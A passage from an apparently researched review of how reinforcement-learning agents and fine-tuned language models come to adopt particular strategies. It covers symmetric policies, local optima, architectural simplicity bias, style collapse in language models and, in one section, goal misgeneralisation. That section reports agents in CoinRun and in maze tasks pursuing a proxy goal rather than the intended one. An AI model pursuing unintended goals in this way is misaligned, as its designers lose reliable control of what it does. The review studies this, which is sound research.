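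Nie and colleagues also paired the equivariant policy network with an ordinary critic, and the error rose to 11.1 cm/s. Abdolhosseini and colleagues made the same change in Walker2D and found that it impaired learning. The critic is not used after training, and the policy network can represent the same gaits with either critic, so any difference must arise during training. However, Nie and colleagues' result is weak evidence on its own because their error varied so much.

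Tests on real robots suggest that a lopsided gait may also exploit the simulator. Su and colleagues' robots trained with ordinary PPO stayed upright in simulation but fell in reality. They suspect that the gaits relied on inaccurate modelling of how feet touch the ground. If so, a gait that is optimal in training could still fail on a real robot.

Policies with imposed symmetry transferred better. A real robot using an equivariant policy trained only on right-handed doors opened both right- and left-handed ones. The robots in *Beyond Topology* (2025) followed mirrored commands that were not in their training. On hardware too, Nie and colleagues' humanoid tracked its commands more accurately than the alternatives, and it could walk on grass, sand and stones.

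Exact symmetry is not always best on hardware, because real robots have uneven weight and unequal motors. In Su and colleagues' turning task, the policy trained on mirrored data handled these differences better than the equivariant network and succeeded in nine out of ten trials. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) also reports that a robot with an uneven load and worn motors climbed boxes using policies trained on mirrored data. An ordinary network can adapt to such differences if training includes them.

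A walker with an equivariant policy can still adapt to an asymmetry it can observe. Yu and colleagues' humanoid carried 10 kg in its right hand and moved its left side more vigorously to compensate. This is consistent with a symmetric policy, which only has to do the reverse when the load is in the left hand. However, as *ReACT* (2026) points out, such a policy can follow speed commands less accurately under some loads than others.

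### When a symmetric policy cannot choose a side

Built-in symmetry has a strict limit. Suppose a situation is its own mirror image, so that M s = s. An equivariant policy must then satisfy

π(s) = π(M s) = M π(s),

which means that its action is its own mirror image too. If the policy outputs a single steering angle, mirroring turns an angle a into −a. The only angle that equals its own negative is zero, so an agent on the centre line walks straight into the pillar.

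A policy that outputs probabilities can avoid this by giving left and right a probability of one half each. It is then equivariant and still goes one way or the other. But robots usually have continuous actions, which many policies draw from a normal distribution. In the neutral situation the mean of this distribution must be zero, so only the noise moves the agent off the centre line. If an engineer switches off the noise after training, the agent hits the pillar.

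An agent near the centre line also has difficulty steering. If the network changes its steering by at most 5 degrees for each centimetre of sideways offset, an agent 1 millimetre from the line can steer by at most half a degree.

For a walker, the neutral situation is standing still with both legs in the same position. From there, an equivariant policy without noise moves both legs in the same way, so every later pose is also symmetric and the walker can hop but never take a step. Abdolhosseini and colleagues sometimes saw policies settle on a hopping gait, and found that small random changes to the starting pose usually prevented it. Their phase-portrait index would not detect this problem, because the movements of two legs that hop together match perfectly.

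Su and colleagues, like Nie and colleagues, give the policy a clock signal instead. Mirroring the walker also shifts its clock by half a cycle, so no situation is its own mirror image. The policy can therefore lift the left foot at the start of the cycle and the right foot half a cycle later while remaining exactly equivariant. The initial clock setting determines which foot moves first.

### A runner on its back

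Some strange gaits have nothing to do with left-right symmetry. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a half-cheetah, a simulated runner with one front and one back leg, that learned to run on its back. Irpan regards this as a poor local optimum. He guesses that the agent first learned to fall forwards, which earned some reward, then learned to flip over, and then learned to move along on its back because that was easier than getting up.

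On this account, the agent's early behaviour determined what it practised next. As with the two turns behind the pillar, getting up only increases the agent's reward if it can already run upright, and an agent on its back never practises running upright. The final policy may well be a local optimum, but a video of the gait isn't enough to show this.

### One simple architecture, many gaits

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained walkers without neural networks. Each action was a weighted sum of the robot's (usually rescaled) sensor readings. To improve the weights θ, their algorithm picks many random directions δ and measures the return at θ + νδ and θ − νδ for a small ν. It multiplies each direction by the difference between its two returns, then moves θ in proportion to the average of the results. Some versions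 ignore directions that gave poor returns both ways.

At first, some walkers learned to stand still for a thousand steps, probably because of the reward function. The humanoid earns 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen, so standing still for a full episode earns nearly 5,000. Suppose an early attempt at walking earns 1 extra point per step but ends in a fall after 200 steps. It earns only 1,200, so the algorithm learns to avoid it. Without the bonus for staying up, the same attempt earns 200 and standing still earns nothing. Mania and colleagues thought such behaviour was probably a local optimum, so they removed the bonus during training.

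Mania and colleagues then trained each robot with 100 different seeds. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. These gaits appeared in runs where training was slow, so they probably earned less reward than the best gaits. Of all the runs that fell short of high rewards, some reached them with enough further training, while others settled on behaviour that Mania and colleagues describe as locally optimal.

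Neither the architecture nor the initial weights can explain the differences between these gaits, because every run used the same architecture and started with all weights at zero. The seed changed only the random directions that the algorithm tried and the randomness in the simulator. A policy with no hidden layers could produce all these gaits, so a one-legged hop doesn't require a preference specific to deep networks. Zero weights favour neither leg, so if the simulated body and its sensor readings are symmetric, humanoids that hop on the left leg should be as common as those that hop on the right.

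## How much does the architecture itself favour one solution?

Researchers can study the architecture's influence on its own by skipping training. They draw networks' weights at random and keep only the networks that happen to perform the task. If some solutions turn up much more often than others, the difference must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

This method has produced good evidence that common architectures favour simple functions, but nearly all of that evidence comes from supervised learning, mostly on small image-classification tasks. Researchers have used the method far less on agents that learn from reward, and the largest study of retrained agents found that agents with the same architecture can learn several different solutions.

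### A preference that needs no training

Random weights can favour one policy even when the network can represent every policy. In the corridor that requires twenty left-or-right choices, suppose the agent has a separate weight w_i for each junction and one weight b shared by all of them, and goes right at junction i whenever w_i + b is above zero. It can represent all 2²⁰ routes, about a million.

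Now draw all 21 weights independently from the same normal distribution. The agent goes right everywhere if every w_i is larger than −b. Since −b has the same distribution as the other weights, this means that −b must be the smallest of 21 interchangeable numbers, which has a probability of 1/21. For one particular route with ten left turns and ten right turns, the weights for the left turns must all fall below −b and the others above it. The probability of this is

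10! · 10! / 21! ≈ 1 / 3,900,000.

If both routes earned the same reward, random sampling would find the first 184,756 times as often as the second. Without the shared weight, every route would have the same probability, about one in a million, so that single weight creates the strong preference for repeating the same turn.

For any network, let P(f) be the probability that random weights produce the function f. Among the functions that fit a set of training examples S, the probability becomes

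P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. The data rule some functions out but don't change the ranking of the rest.

### Does gradient training follow the same ranking?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared this ranking with the functions that training finds. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a classifier, bases each update on a small batch of examples. The researchers trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, repeating this up to a million times from new random weights. Each run stopped when the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly.

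They then recorded each network's answers on 100 new images and counted two networks as the same function if all 100 answers agreed. This allows 2¹⁰⁰ functions, or about 10³⁰. Random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers estimated P(f | S) with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of a randomly initialised network with infinitely wide layers.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two estimates of each function's probability usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. On average, the functions from random sampling got 1.61% of the new images wrong, and the trained networks got 1.88% wrong. A function chosen without any preference from those that fit the training images would get about half of the new ones wrong.

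Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main reason such networks generalise, and that the optimiser has a smaller effect. They found similar agreement for other architectures and optimisers, including a recurrent network that classified film reviews. The optimiser's batch size did change how often training found each function. Their comparison relies on an approximation for very wide networks and covers only tasks with two possible answers.

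In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) sampled networks at random instead of training them. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeats this until a network fits the training images. This is feasible only with very little data, so they used between 2 and 32 images from two classes. Their network had more than 10,000 weights, enough that it could fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Yet the guessed networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained with SGD. They explain this with the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that solutions that generalise well take up more of the weight space than solutions that don't.

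The similarity holds only between networks with similar training losses. Two networks can both classify every training image correctly, but the one that separates the classes by a wider margin has a lower loss. Most successful guesses have a fairly high loss, and Chiang and colleagues note that SGD would look much better if they had not matched the losses. The matched comparison therefore leaves out an advantage of gradient training, which reaches low-loss solutions that guessing seldom finds.

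Later studies mostly support a role for the architecture but differ on how much the optimiser adds. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reproduced the guess-and-check result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) found that wider layers made SGD-trained networks generalise better but made little difference to randomly sampled networks, whereas Chiang and colleagues had found that randomly sampled networks also improved with width.

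A theoretical result suggests that how much the architecture favours one solution depends on the network's width and depth. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. It proves that guess and check generalises better as the network gets deeper but worse as it gets wider, eventually doing worse than gradient descent.

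Researchers can also start from a trained network and estimate how much of the surrounding weight space gives similar behaviour. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) finds that overfitted networks occupy smaller volumes, as the volume hypothesis predicts. A related measure, the *local learning coefficient*, estimates a solution's complexity from the geometry of the loss landscape around it.

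### Random weights as policies

A researcher could apply the same test to agents by drawing random weights, running some episodes and keeping every policy whose return is high enough. But a policy only needs to act well in the situations it reaches, while a classifier must answer correctly on every training example. An agent that always passes the pillar on the left never sees what lies behind it on the right. Rewards don't constrain what it would do there, so the architecture and the initial weights have more influence on that behaviour.

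*Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019), the best-known work on policies without trained weights, searched for architectures that work when every connection has the same weight, and tested each one with several values of that weight. Some of the resulting networks could swing up a pole or control a simulated two-legged walker, so an architecture can contain much of a policy. However, the search was a form of training, because it kept the architectures that earned the most reward. The results therefore don't show which solutions a standard network is biased towards before anyone has adapted it to the task.

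### Building a preference for simple functions into agents

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, designed an architecture to favour simple functions and tested whether agents learned better with it. They measured simplicity before training, using a method from *Neural Redshift*. They fed an untrained network pairs of numbers from a 300-by-300 grid and treated its outputs as the pixels of a greyscale picture. The picture consists mainly of low frequencies if the output changes slowly across the grid, and mainly of high frequencies if it changes rapidly.

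With F(k) for the strength of frequency k, the complexity of the function is the average frequency,

c = Σ_k k·F(k) / Σ_k F(k).

A picture with 90% of its strength at frequency 1 and 10% at frequency 11 has a complexity c of 2. If half is at each frequency, the complexity is 6. The simplicity score of an architecture is the average of 1/c over 100 random initialisations, so these two pictures would contribute values of 0.5 and about 0.17.

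SimBa has three main components. It rescales each input using the mean and variance observed so far. Its *residual* blocks add a correction to their input instead of replacing it, which leaves a direct linear path through the network. *Layer normalisation* keeps the signals inside the network at a steady scale. Residual blocks and layer normalisation each raise the simplicity score, and the score is highest when the network has both.

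Researchers tested the SimBa network design by training agents with SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, to control simulated humanoids and dogs. The maximum return was 1,000. Compared with a standard fully connected network, adding residual connections raised the average return by 50 points, adding layer normalisation raised it by 150, and the complete SimBa design raised it by 550. Standard networks did worse as their size increased from 0.1 million to 17 million weights, while SimBa networks did better. SimBa also helped PPO agents in Craftax, a game in which they gather materials, make tools and fight enemies.

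Simplicity may not be the reason for these gains. Across twelve architectures of almost equal size, the correlation between simplicity score and return was 0.54, so the score accounts for about 29% of the variance in return. The correlation was 0.79 among the architectures that rescale their inputs. Eight of the twelve were variants of SimBa, so the sample is narrow. Removing the input rescaling raised the simplicity score but sharply reduced the return. Lee and colleagues suspect that their uniform grid of test inputs does not capture the benefit of rescaling, because real observations are much less even.

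SimBa networks also had fewer inactive units than standard ones during training, which suggests that they lost less plasticity. They kept improving when the algorithm made more updates per step, even without the resets that help against primacy bias. The architecture may therefore help mainly by keeping the network trainable, but this explanation is also incomplete, because removing single components lowered returns without much effect on most measures of plasticity.

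The benefit also seems to come mostly from the critic, since enlarging it generally improved performance, while enlarging the policy network tended to reduce it. Better value estimates could lead to a better policy without making the policy simpler. Lee and colleagues measured simplicity in untrained networks, so their results don't show that the final policies were simpler, or that SimBa would change which of two equally good routes an agent takes.

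### The same architecture can organise a task differently

The training objective can change what a network learns even when the architecture is fixed. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to find a goal in a maze that requires six left-or-right choices. One used PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly. The other used DQN (deep Q-network), which learns to predict the return from each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. The two networks had identical layers except for their outputs, and both solved the maze.

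The researchers examined how each network represented the maze by recording the activity of its units at every position and measuring how similar the patterns were for different pairs of positions. Two positions can be similar because they are equivalent in the task or because they require the same action. For example, in a two-by-two grid with the goal in the top-right corner, the top-left and bottom-right cells are equivalent because they are mirror images across the diagonal through the goal, and each is one step from it. But the agent must go right from the top-left cell and up from the bottom-right cell. Two cells can also require the same action without being equivalent, such as when one is much closer to the goal.

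DQN produced similar patterns for equivalent positions, and PPO did so for positions that required the same action. This fits their objectives, because DQN has to predict expected return, which is the same for equivalent positions, while PPO only has to select an action.

Overlap between the two groupings could not explain the result for PPO. Of all pairs of positions, 2.4% were equivalent and 30% shared a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also equivalent. However, 62% of the equivalent pairs shared a best action, which would explain why DQN's patterns also showed a little similarity by action.

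DQN and PPO differ in their training data as well as their objectives, because DQN learns from stored experience and PPO only from recent attempts. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third agent with Deep SARSA(n), which predicts returns like DQN but learns from recent attempts like PPO. They used a smaller maze with extra rewards for approaching the goal, and retrained DQN and PPO in it. The SARSA network grouped equivalent positions together, as DQN did. This makes the objective a better explanation for the grouping than the use of stored or recent data, although other differences between the algorithms could also contribute.

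The original comparison trained only one network with each algorithm in the larger maze, so it doesn't show how much the patterns vary between random seeds. In pole balancing, both algorithms grouped situations by action, but only DQN also grouped mirror-image situations. In the video game Pong, DQN tended only slightly to group mirror-image situations.

Such internal differences may affect what an agent can learn next. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game and then moved them to another, for six combinations of three games. Earlier training raised DQN's score in four combinations, made no difference in one and greatly reduced it in the remaining one. It lowered PPO's average score in five of the six, sometimes only slightly. These results are only suggestive, because the study used three seeds per setting and did not directly manipulate the internal patterns.

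### When an agent pursues the wrong goal

People often use simplicity to explain *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues described several examples in *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022). In the platform game CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin is moved, the trained agent still avoids enemies and runs to the end, but it often ignores the coin. Similarly, an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese that is always near the top-right corner of a maze learns to head for that corner.

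During training, "go to the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward, so getting stuck in a worse local optimum can't explain why the agent learned to go to the end. Di Langosco and colleagues explain it by simplicity instead. To reach the end, the agent just runs right, which requires less information from the screen than finding a coin does, so a network that favours simple functions should learn to run right.

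This explanation is plausible, but it needs a measure of simplicity that we can calculate before seeing what the agent does. Otherwise we could call whichever rule the agent learned the simple one. The explanation also predicts that agents with the same architecture, training levels and rewards will usually learn the same rule, whatever the random seed.

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyses an agent that had learned to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. Neither goal adequately describes what it had learned, so it makes little sense to ask which one the architecture preferred. What an agent pursues can also depend on when training stops, since the corner-seeking agent of Elliott and colleagues later learned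 to go straight to the goal.

### A choice between colour and shape

Di Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze and then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents reliably chose the gem across several runs with different seeds. This looks like an architectural preference for colour over shape, since colour is directly available in the input, whereas a network has to compute shape from several pixels.

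Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the image resolution in the original test. The program shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 large mazes, this made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. An agent may therefore have gone to the gem because it could not see the line.

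They built a simpler version with a five-by-five maze, pure colours, and objects that stay visible after shrinking. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. For each training setup, they usually trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, and they tested every agent in 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

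The researchers measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object accidentally stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time. Reaching an object first in 80% of mazes therefore counts as a full preference for it.

| Goal in training | Background | Choice in the test | Result across 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | Red line or yellow gem | Most agents strongly preferred the gem, several had no preference |
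| Yellow line | Textured | Green line or yellow gem | Many agents preferred the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line | Black | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, many agents without a strong preference |
| Red line | Black | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |

A general preference for colour does not easily explain the second row. In both tests, the agent must choose between the right shape in the wrong colour and the right colour in the wrong shape, but its choice changes when the line is green instead of red.

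Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how the agent receives colour. Each picture consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line in the red grid, the green grid or both. An agent that relies on the red grid can barely detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem, while one that relies on the green grid can detect the line.

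Agents that preferred a green line to a red one tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In the experiment with black backgrounds, this relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents, leaving 44% unexplained. An agent that looks only at the green grid sees both the green line and the yellow gem at full brightness, so it can prefer the line only because of its shape or size. Some agents therefore also seem to have learned something about shape.

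### Which preferences survive a new seed?

Red versus green is a good test of architectural bias because a standard network treats the two colours alike. Swapping the red and green weights in the first layer gives a network that responds to green as the original did to red, and both networks are equally likely at initialisation. As with left- and right-going agents, this symmetry means that any consistent preference for one colour across many seeds must come from the task or its data.

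The experiments fit this prediction. With textured backgrounds, most agents behaved as if they relied on green: they chose the gem over the red line, and many chose the green line over the gem. The textures contain more of some colours than others, and when the researchers used a plain grey background, the asymmetry between red and green disappeared. The consistent preference across seeds therefore came from the textures, and without them the seed determined which colour an agent relied on.

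A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent computes a score from the red and green channels, with weights r and g, and goes right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. The backgrounds make a yellow goal three times as visible in green as in red, so the score is r + 3g when the goal is on the right and −(r + 3g) when it is on the left. The agent succeeds in training if r + 3g > 0. In a test with a green object on the right and a red one on the left, it goes to the green one if 3g − r > 0.

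If both weights, r and g, come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, about 80% of the random agents that succeed in training choose green. Gradient training strengthens this preference because it changes g three times as fast as r. An agent that starts with small random weights will almost always choose green after enough training. If yellow is equally visible in both colours, training adds the same amount to both weights, and whichever was larger at the start stays larger. Half of the agents then choose red and half choose green, depending on the seed.

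The symmetry argument doesn't apply to the choice between colour and shape, because no swap of weights turns one into the other, so an architecture could favour colour across all seeds. The fourth row of the table is the best test of this, since the yellow line and the red gem are both visible in the red grid, where the agents had learned to find their goal. The agents split roughly evenly between them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected no misgeneralisation here and have no explanation for the result. The split is evidence against a strong preference for either colour or shape in this network, although they caution that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn general concepts of either.

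The seed in these experiments changed both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the differences between agents could come from either, or from the agents' random actions. Training several agents from the same initial weights on different mazes, and several from different initial weights on the same mazes, would help separate these causes.

Rare solutions are another reason to train many agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour grids. One agent did worse than random movement when both test lines were pure red, green or blue. Only one agent was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a solution appears in one of every 512 runs, training ten agents gives about a 2% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance requires about 1,500 agents.

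## Does the same question arise for pretrained language models?

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Pretraining teaches it to predict the tokens in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards whole answers, for example when a program verifies the solution to a maths problem. By then the model already has tendencies, such as solving most problems with a short program and a few in prose.

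This starting policy takes over much of the role that architecture plays for an agent trained from scratch. An untrained network's architecture and random initial weights determine which behaviours are likely at first, whereas a language model's pretraining text has already made some behaviours common and others rare.

Repeated runs therefore provide less evidence about the architecture. Runs from one pretrained model share their initial weights, so the symmetry argument about left-going and right-going agents doesn't apply. If every run goes left, the pretraining text may have contained more left turns. Varying the initial weights properly requires pretraining several models, which is expensive, so much of the cleanest evidence comes from small models.

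A language model may keep a habit it had before reinforcement learning because training got stuck close to the pretrained model, even though better strategies existed. Training might also have been able to reinforce several strategies equally well, and reinforced this one because the pretrained model already used it. A third possibility is that the update rule favours small changes.

### When the better strategy is rare at the start

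Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, controlled the starting policy by writing all the pretraining text themselves. The text records 9 million puzzle games. In a typical one, a locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in a share ν of cases the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

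ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2^k).

With ν = 0.05, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. A player with one attempt left should use the hammer once the probability exceeds about 44%, so it should switch after the second failure.

A scripted player switched with these probabilities, and small language models trained on its games learned nearly the same ones. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. The models' probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. Both changes favour the better choice, but that choice was also already the more common one, so these results don't show whether the models shifted towards it because it was better or because it was more common.

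A second experiment separated them by making the switch rare. Most of the pretraining games now came from a player who tried the key four times before switching. The architecture, reward and update rule stayed the same. When the pretraining text showed the switch in 1 of every 23 decisions made after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer.

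More training overcame many of these failures, even though they look like local optima. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 new runs learned the switch with four or eight times the budget. Of 30 failed runs that were continued, 21 then succeeded.

The delay comes from how GRPO learns. If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, the model doesn't change, and it can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the starting model to calculate the expected number of such groups in each run. The chance of learning the switch was 10% with 10 expected groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80.

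This also explains why large groups did badly. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 256, a run covers only 400 puzzles. About 20 of those have a changed lock, so the run cannot reach 35 successful groups. Only 1 of 10 such runs learned the switch, compared with 9 of 10 for groups of 4 or 16.

Near the threshold, whether a run learned to switch tools depended on chance, and the result was usually the same for all nine obstacles. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of them and 53 on all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Shared weights can create local optima, but here they extended what the model learned from success to situations where it had never succeeded, which a tabular policy could not have done.

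The researchers then varied the update rule and the model size. Lower learning rates or plain SGD raised the number of successful groups needed two- to threefold, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters. The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle world, and all of these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

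The starting policy may matter less when rewards are frequent. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) compares random initial weights with weights trained by imitation in a simulated table game. When the reward covered only goals, starting from the imitation-trained weights lengthened episodes by 38 steps on average, although the 95% interval runs from 2 to 75. When the reward also covered intermediate progress, the choice of initial weights had no detectable effect. Each condition had only five seeds.

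How a model samples its attempts can also change the outcome. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when a model's few successes come from a few problems, ordinary training collapses towards those. Sampling attempts from a modified policy that finds more varied successes can delay or prevent this collapse, even with the same starting model.

### One style of answer takes over

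In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on mixtures of mathematical text and worked solutions. Two of the solution sets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, contain programs in recognisably different styles. A third, OpenMathInstruct2, contains prose. The researchers then used PPO to train the models on grade-school maths problems.

Within one pass through the problems, a model typically settled on a single style, usually the one that was most accurate at the start. But two models with 150 million parameters show that neither accuracy nor frequency determines the outcome. The first began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and ended up using TinyGSM. The second model's pretraining text contained twice as much OpenMathInstruct1. It began with similar proportions, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate,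 but it ended up using OpenMathInstruct1, and its overall accuracy dropped as it shifted to that style.

If training only changed how often a model used each style, the model should eventually favour the more accurate one. Zhao and colleagues found that training also improves answers within a style, so the second model's extra practice may have made its OpenMathInstruct1 answers easier to improve. The outcome resembles a local optimum, since a more accurate style was available at the start. However, accuracy should rise as a model approaches a local optimum, at least on the training problems, so poor updates may instead explain the drop in accuracy.

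The dominant style also varied with model size. A one-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets ended up writing prose, although prose was its rarest style at the start and the TinyGSM style was more accurate. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on the same text ended up using the TinyGSM style. The two models differed in their starting policies as well as their size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

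The update rule mainly affected how completely one style replaced the others. Making the KL penalty ten times larger preserved some prose answers, with similar accuracy. Expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the original model on its own correct answers, produced only a mild shift towards one style.

### Mixtures with known ingredients

Barzdukas and colleagues controlled the competing behaviours more tightly. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, on equal numbers of transcripts of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. The same questions appear under both labels.

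Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. Training on B instead made it answer as Bob. Both runs started from the same model, so the choice of rewarded questions determined which character remained after training.

The starting policy still limited the options. A character that answered questions under both labels would have earned as much reward on A as Alice did, but the transcripts contained no such character, and training did not produce one. The loss on B was therefore a consequence of the starting policy, even though the reward determined which character training favoured.

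Another experiment used transcripts from three characters: 80% from one that refused questions dated after 2024, 15% from one that refused those dated after 2025, and 5% from one that refused those dated after 2026. Training on questions dated 2025 rewarded the 2025 and 2026 characters equally. The 2025 character rose to 81% of answers, making it at least four times as common as the 2026 character, up from three times in the transcripts. This fits the rich-get-richer effect in the toy model of tied actions, but the researchers did not test this by swapping the starting shares. Further training on questions dated 2026, which only the 2026 character answers, reversed the lead and brought that character to 96%.

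### Staying close to the starting model

Some evidence points to the update rule. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on maths, science questions and tool use, and tried dozens of settings for each method. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability, even though the algorithm had no explicit KL penalty to keep them close to the original model.

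A small image task shows what staying close means. A network sees a digit, and any digit of the same parity counts as correct. Suppose that for an even digit it initially answers 4 with probability 0.5, 8 with 0.2 and 5 with 0.3. The KL divergence of a new policy from this one is

Σ p_new ln(p_new / p_old).

The closest perfect policy drops the 5 and keeps the ratio between the other two, so it answers 4 about 71% of the time and 8 about 29%. Its divergence is 0.36. Fine-tuning only on the label 8 leads to a divergence of 1.61, although the answers are equally correct.

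Divergence from the starting network explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this task and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the network on labels chosen to minimise this divergence, it forgot even less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from the distribution of answers that the network learned, and supervised training could match that advantage.

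The researchers also compared methods that learn from the model's current answers with methods that learn from a fixed set, both with and without penalties for wrong answers. Learning from current answers kept the model closer to its starting point, whereas another group had attributed this effect to the penalties.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that policy gradient methods reach the closest solution, but this can't hold for every such method. If a model had a separate logit for each digit, training it with the ordinary gradient would eventually make it answer 4 every time. Its divergence would be 0.69, which is less than if it always answered 8 but about twice the minimum. So one style can take over, as in Zhao and colleagues' models, even if training is biased towards small changes.

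### Where the weights change

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar bias in the weights. In the published models they examined, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. They also compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed by either run in a pair were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The runs clearly shared a pattern, but the sets of weights they changed were far from identical.

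Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by three mechanisms, which they call gates. The first is that each update changes the policy only slightly. If K is the largest KL divergence that one step can cause, the change in the weights is at most about

√(2K/μ),

where μ is a lower limit on how strongly the policy responds to the weights being changed. A K four times smaller halves this limit. In a run with no KL penalty, the measured divergence did stay bounded. However, a limit on each step doesn't limit how far many steps can go, or determine which weights change.

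The second mechanism concerns direction. A weight matrix amplifies some input patterns much more than others, and Zhu and colleagues propose that small policy updates avoid these *principal directions*. Several tests support this:

- **Direction:** reinforcement learning barely rotated the principal directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more.
- **Frozen weights:** training only the weights outside the principal directions, plus the smallest ones, closely followed ordinary training with about 70% of the parameters. Training only the principal weights gave the slowest progress.
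- **Added matrices:** LoRA leaves the original weights frozen and trains small matrices added to them. A variant that starts these along the principal directions brought no clear gain and often collapsed at higher learning rates.

In a further test, the researchers rotated the weights of selected layers without changing what the network computes. In those layers, the overlap between the weights updated in this run and in an unrotated run fell to chance, while it stayed high elsewhere. Since the starting policy was identical, the location of the updates must depend on how pretraining arranged the weights. But rotation moves every direction to new coordinates, so even an equivalent update would fall on different weights, and the test therefore doesn't show that training avoids the principal directions.

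The third mechanism is rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. The gap is about 0.008 just above 1 and about 0.00006 near 0.01. Rounding removes any change smaller than half the gap. Larger updates should therefore survive, and most of the apparent sparsity did disappear when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate.

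Rounding also weakens part of the evidence for the second mechanism. Principal weights tend to be large, so small updates to them are more likely to be rounded away. The rotation measurements are less affected by rounding, but the published models also differed in training data and settings, so step size could explain part of the contrast with supervised fine-tuning. None of these tests measures which of two equally good strategies a model adopts.

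### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Alibaba's maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

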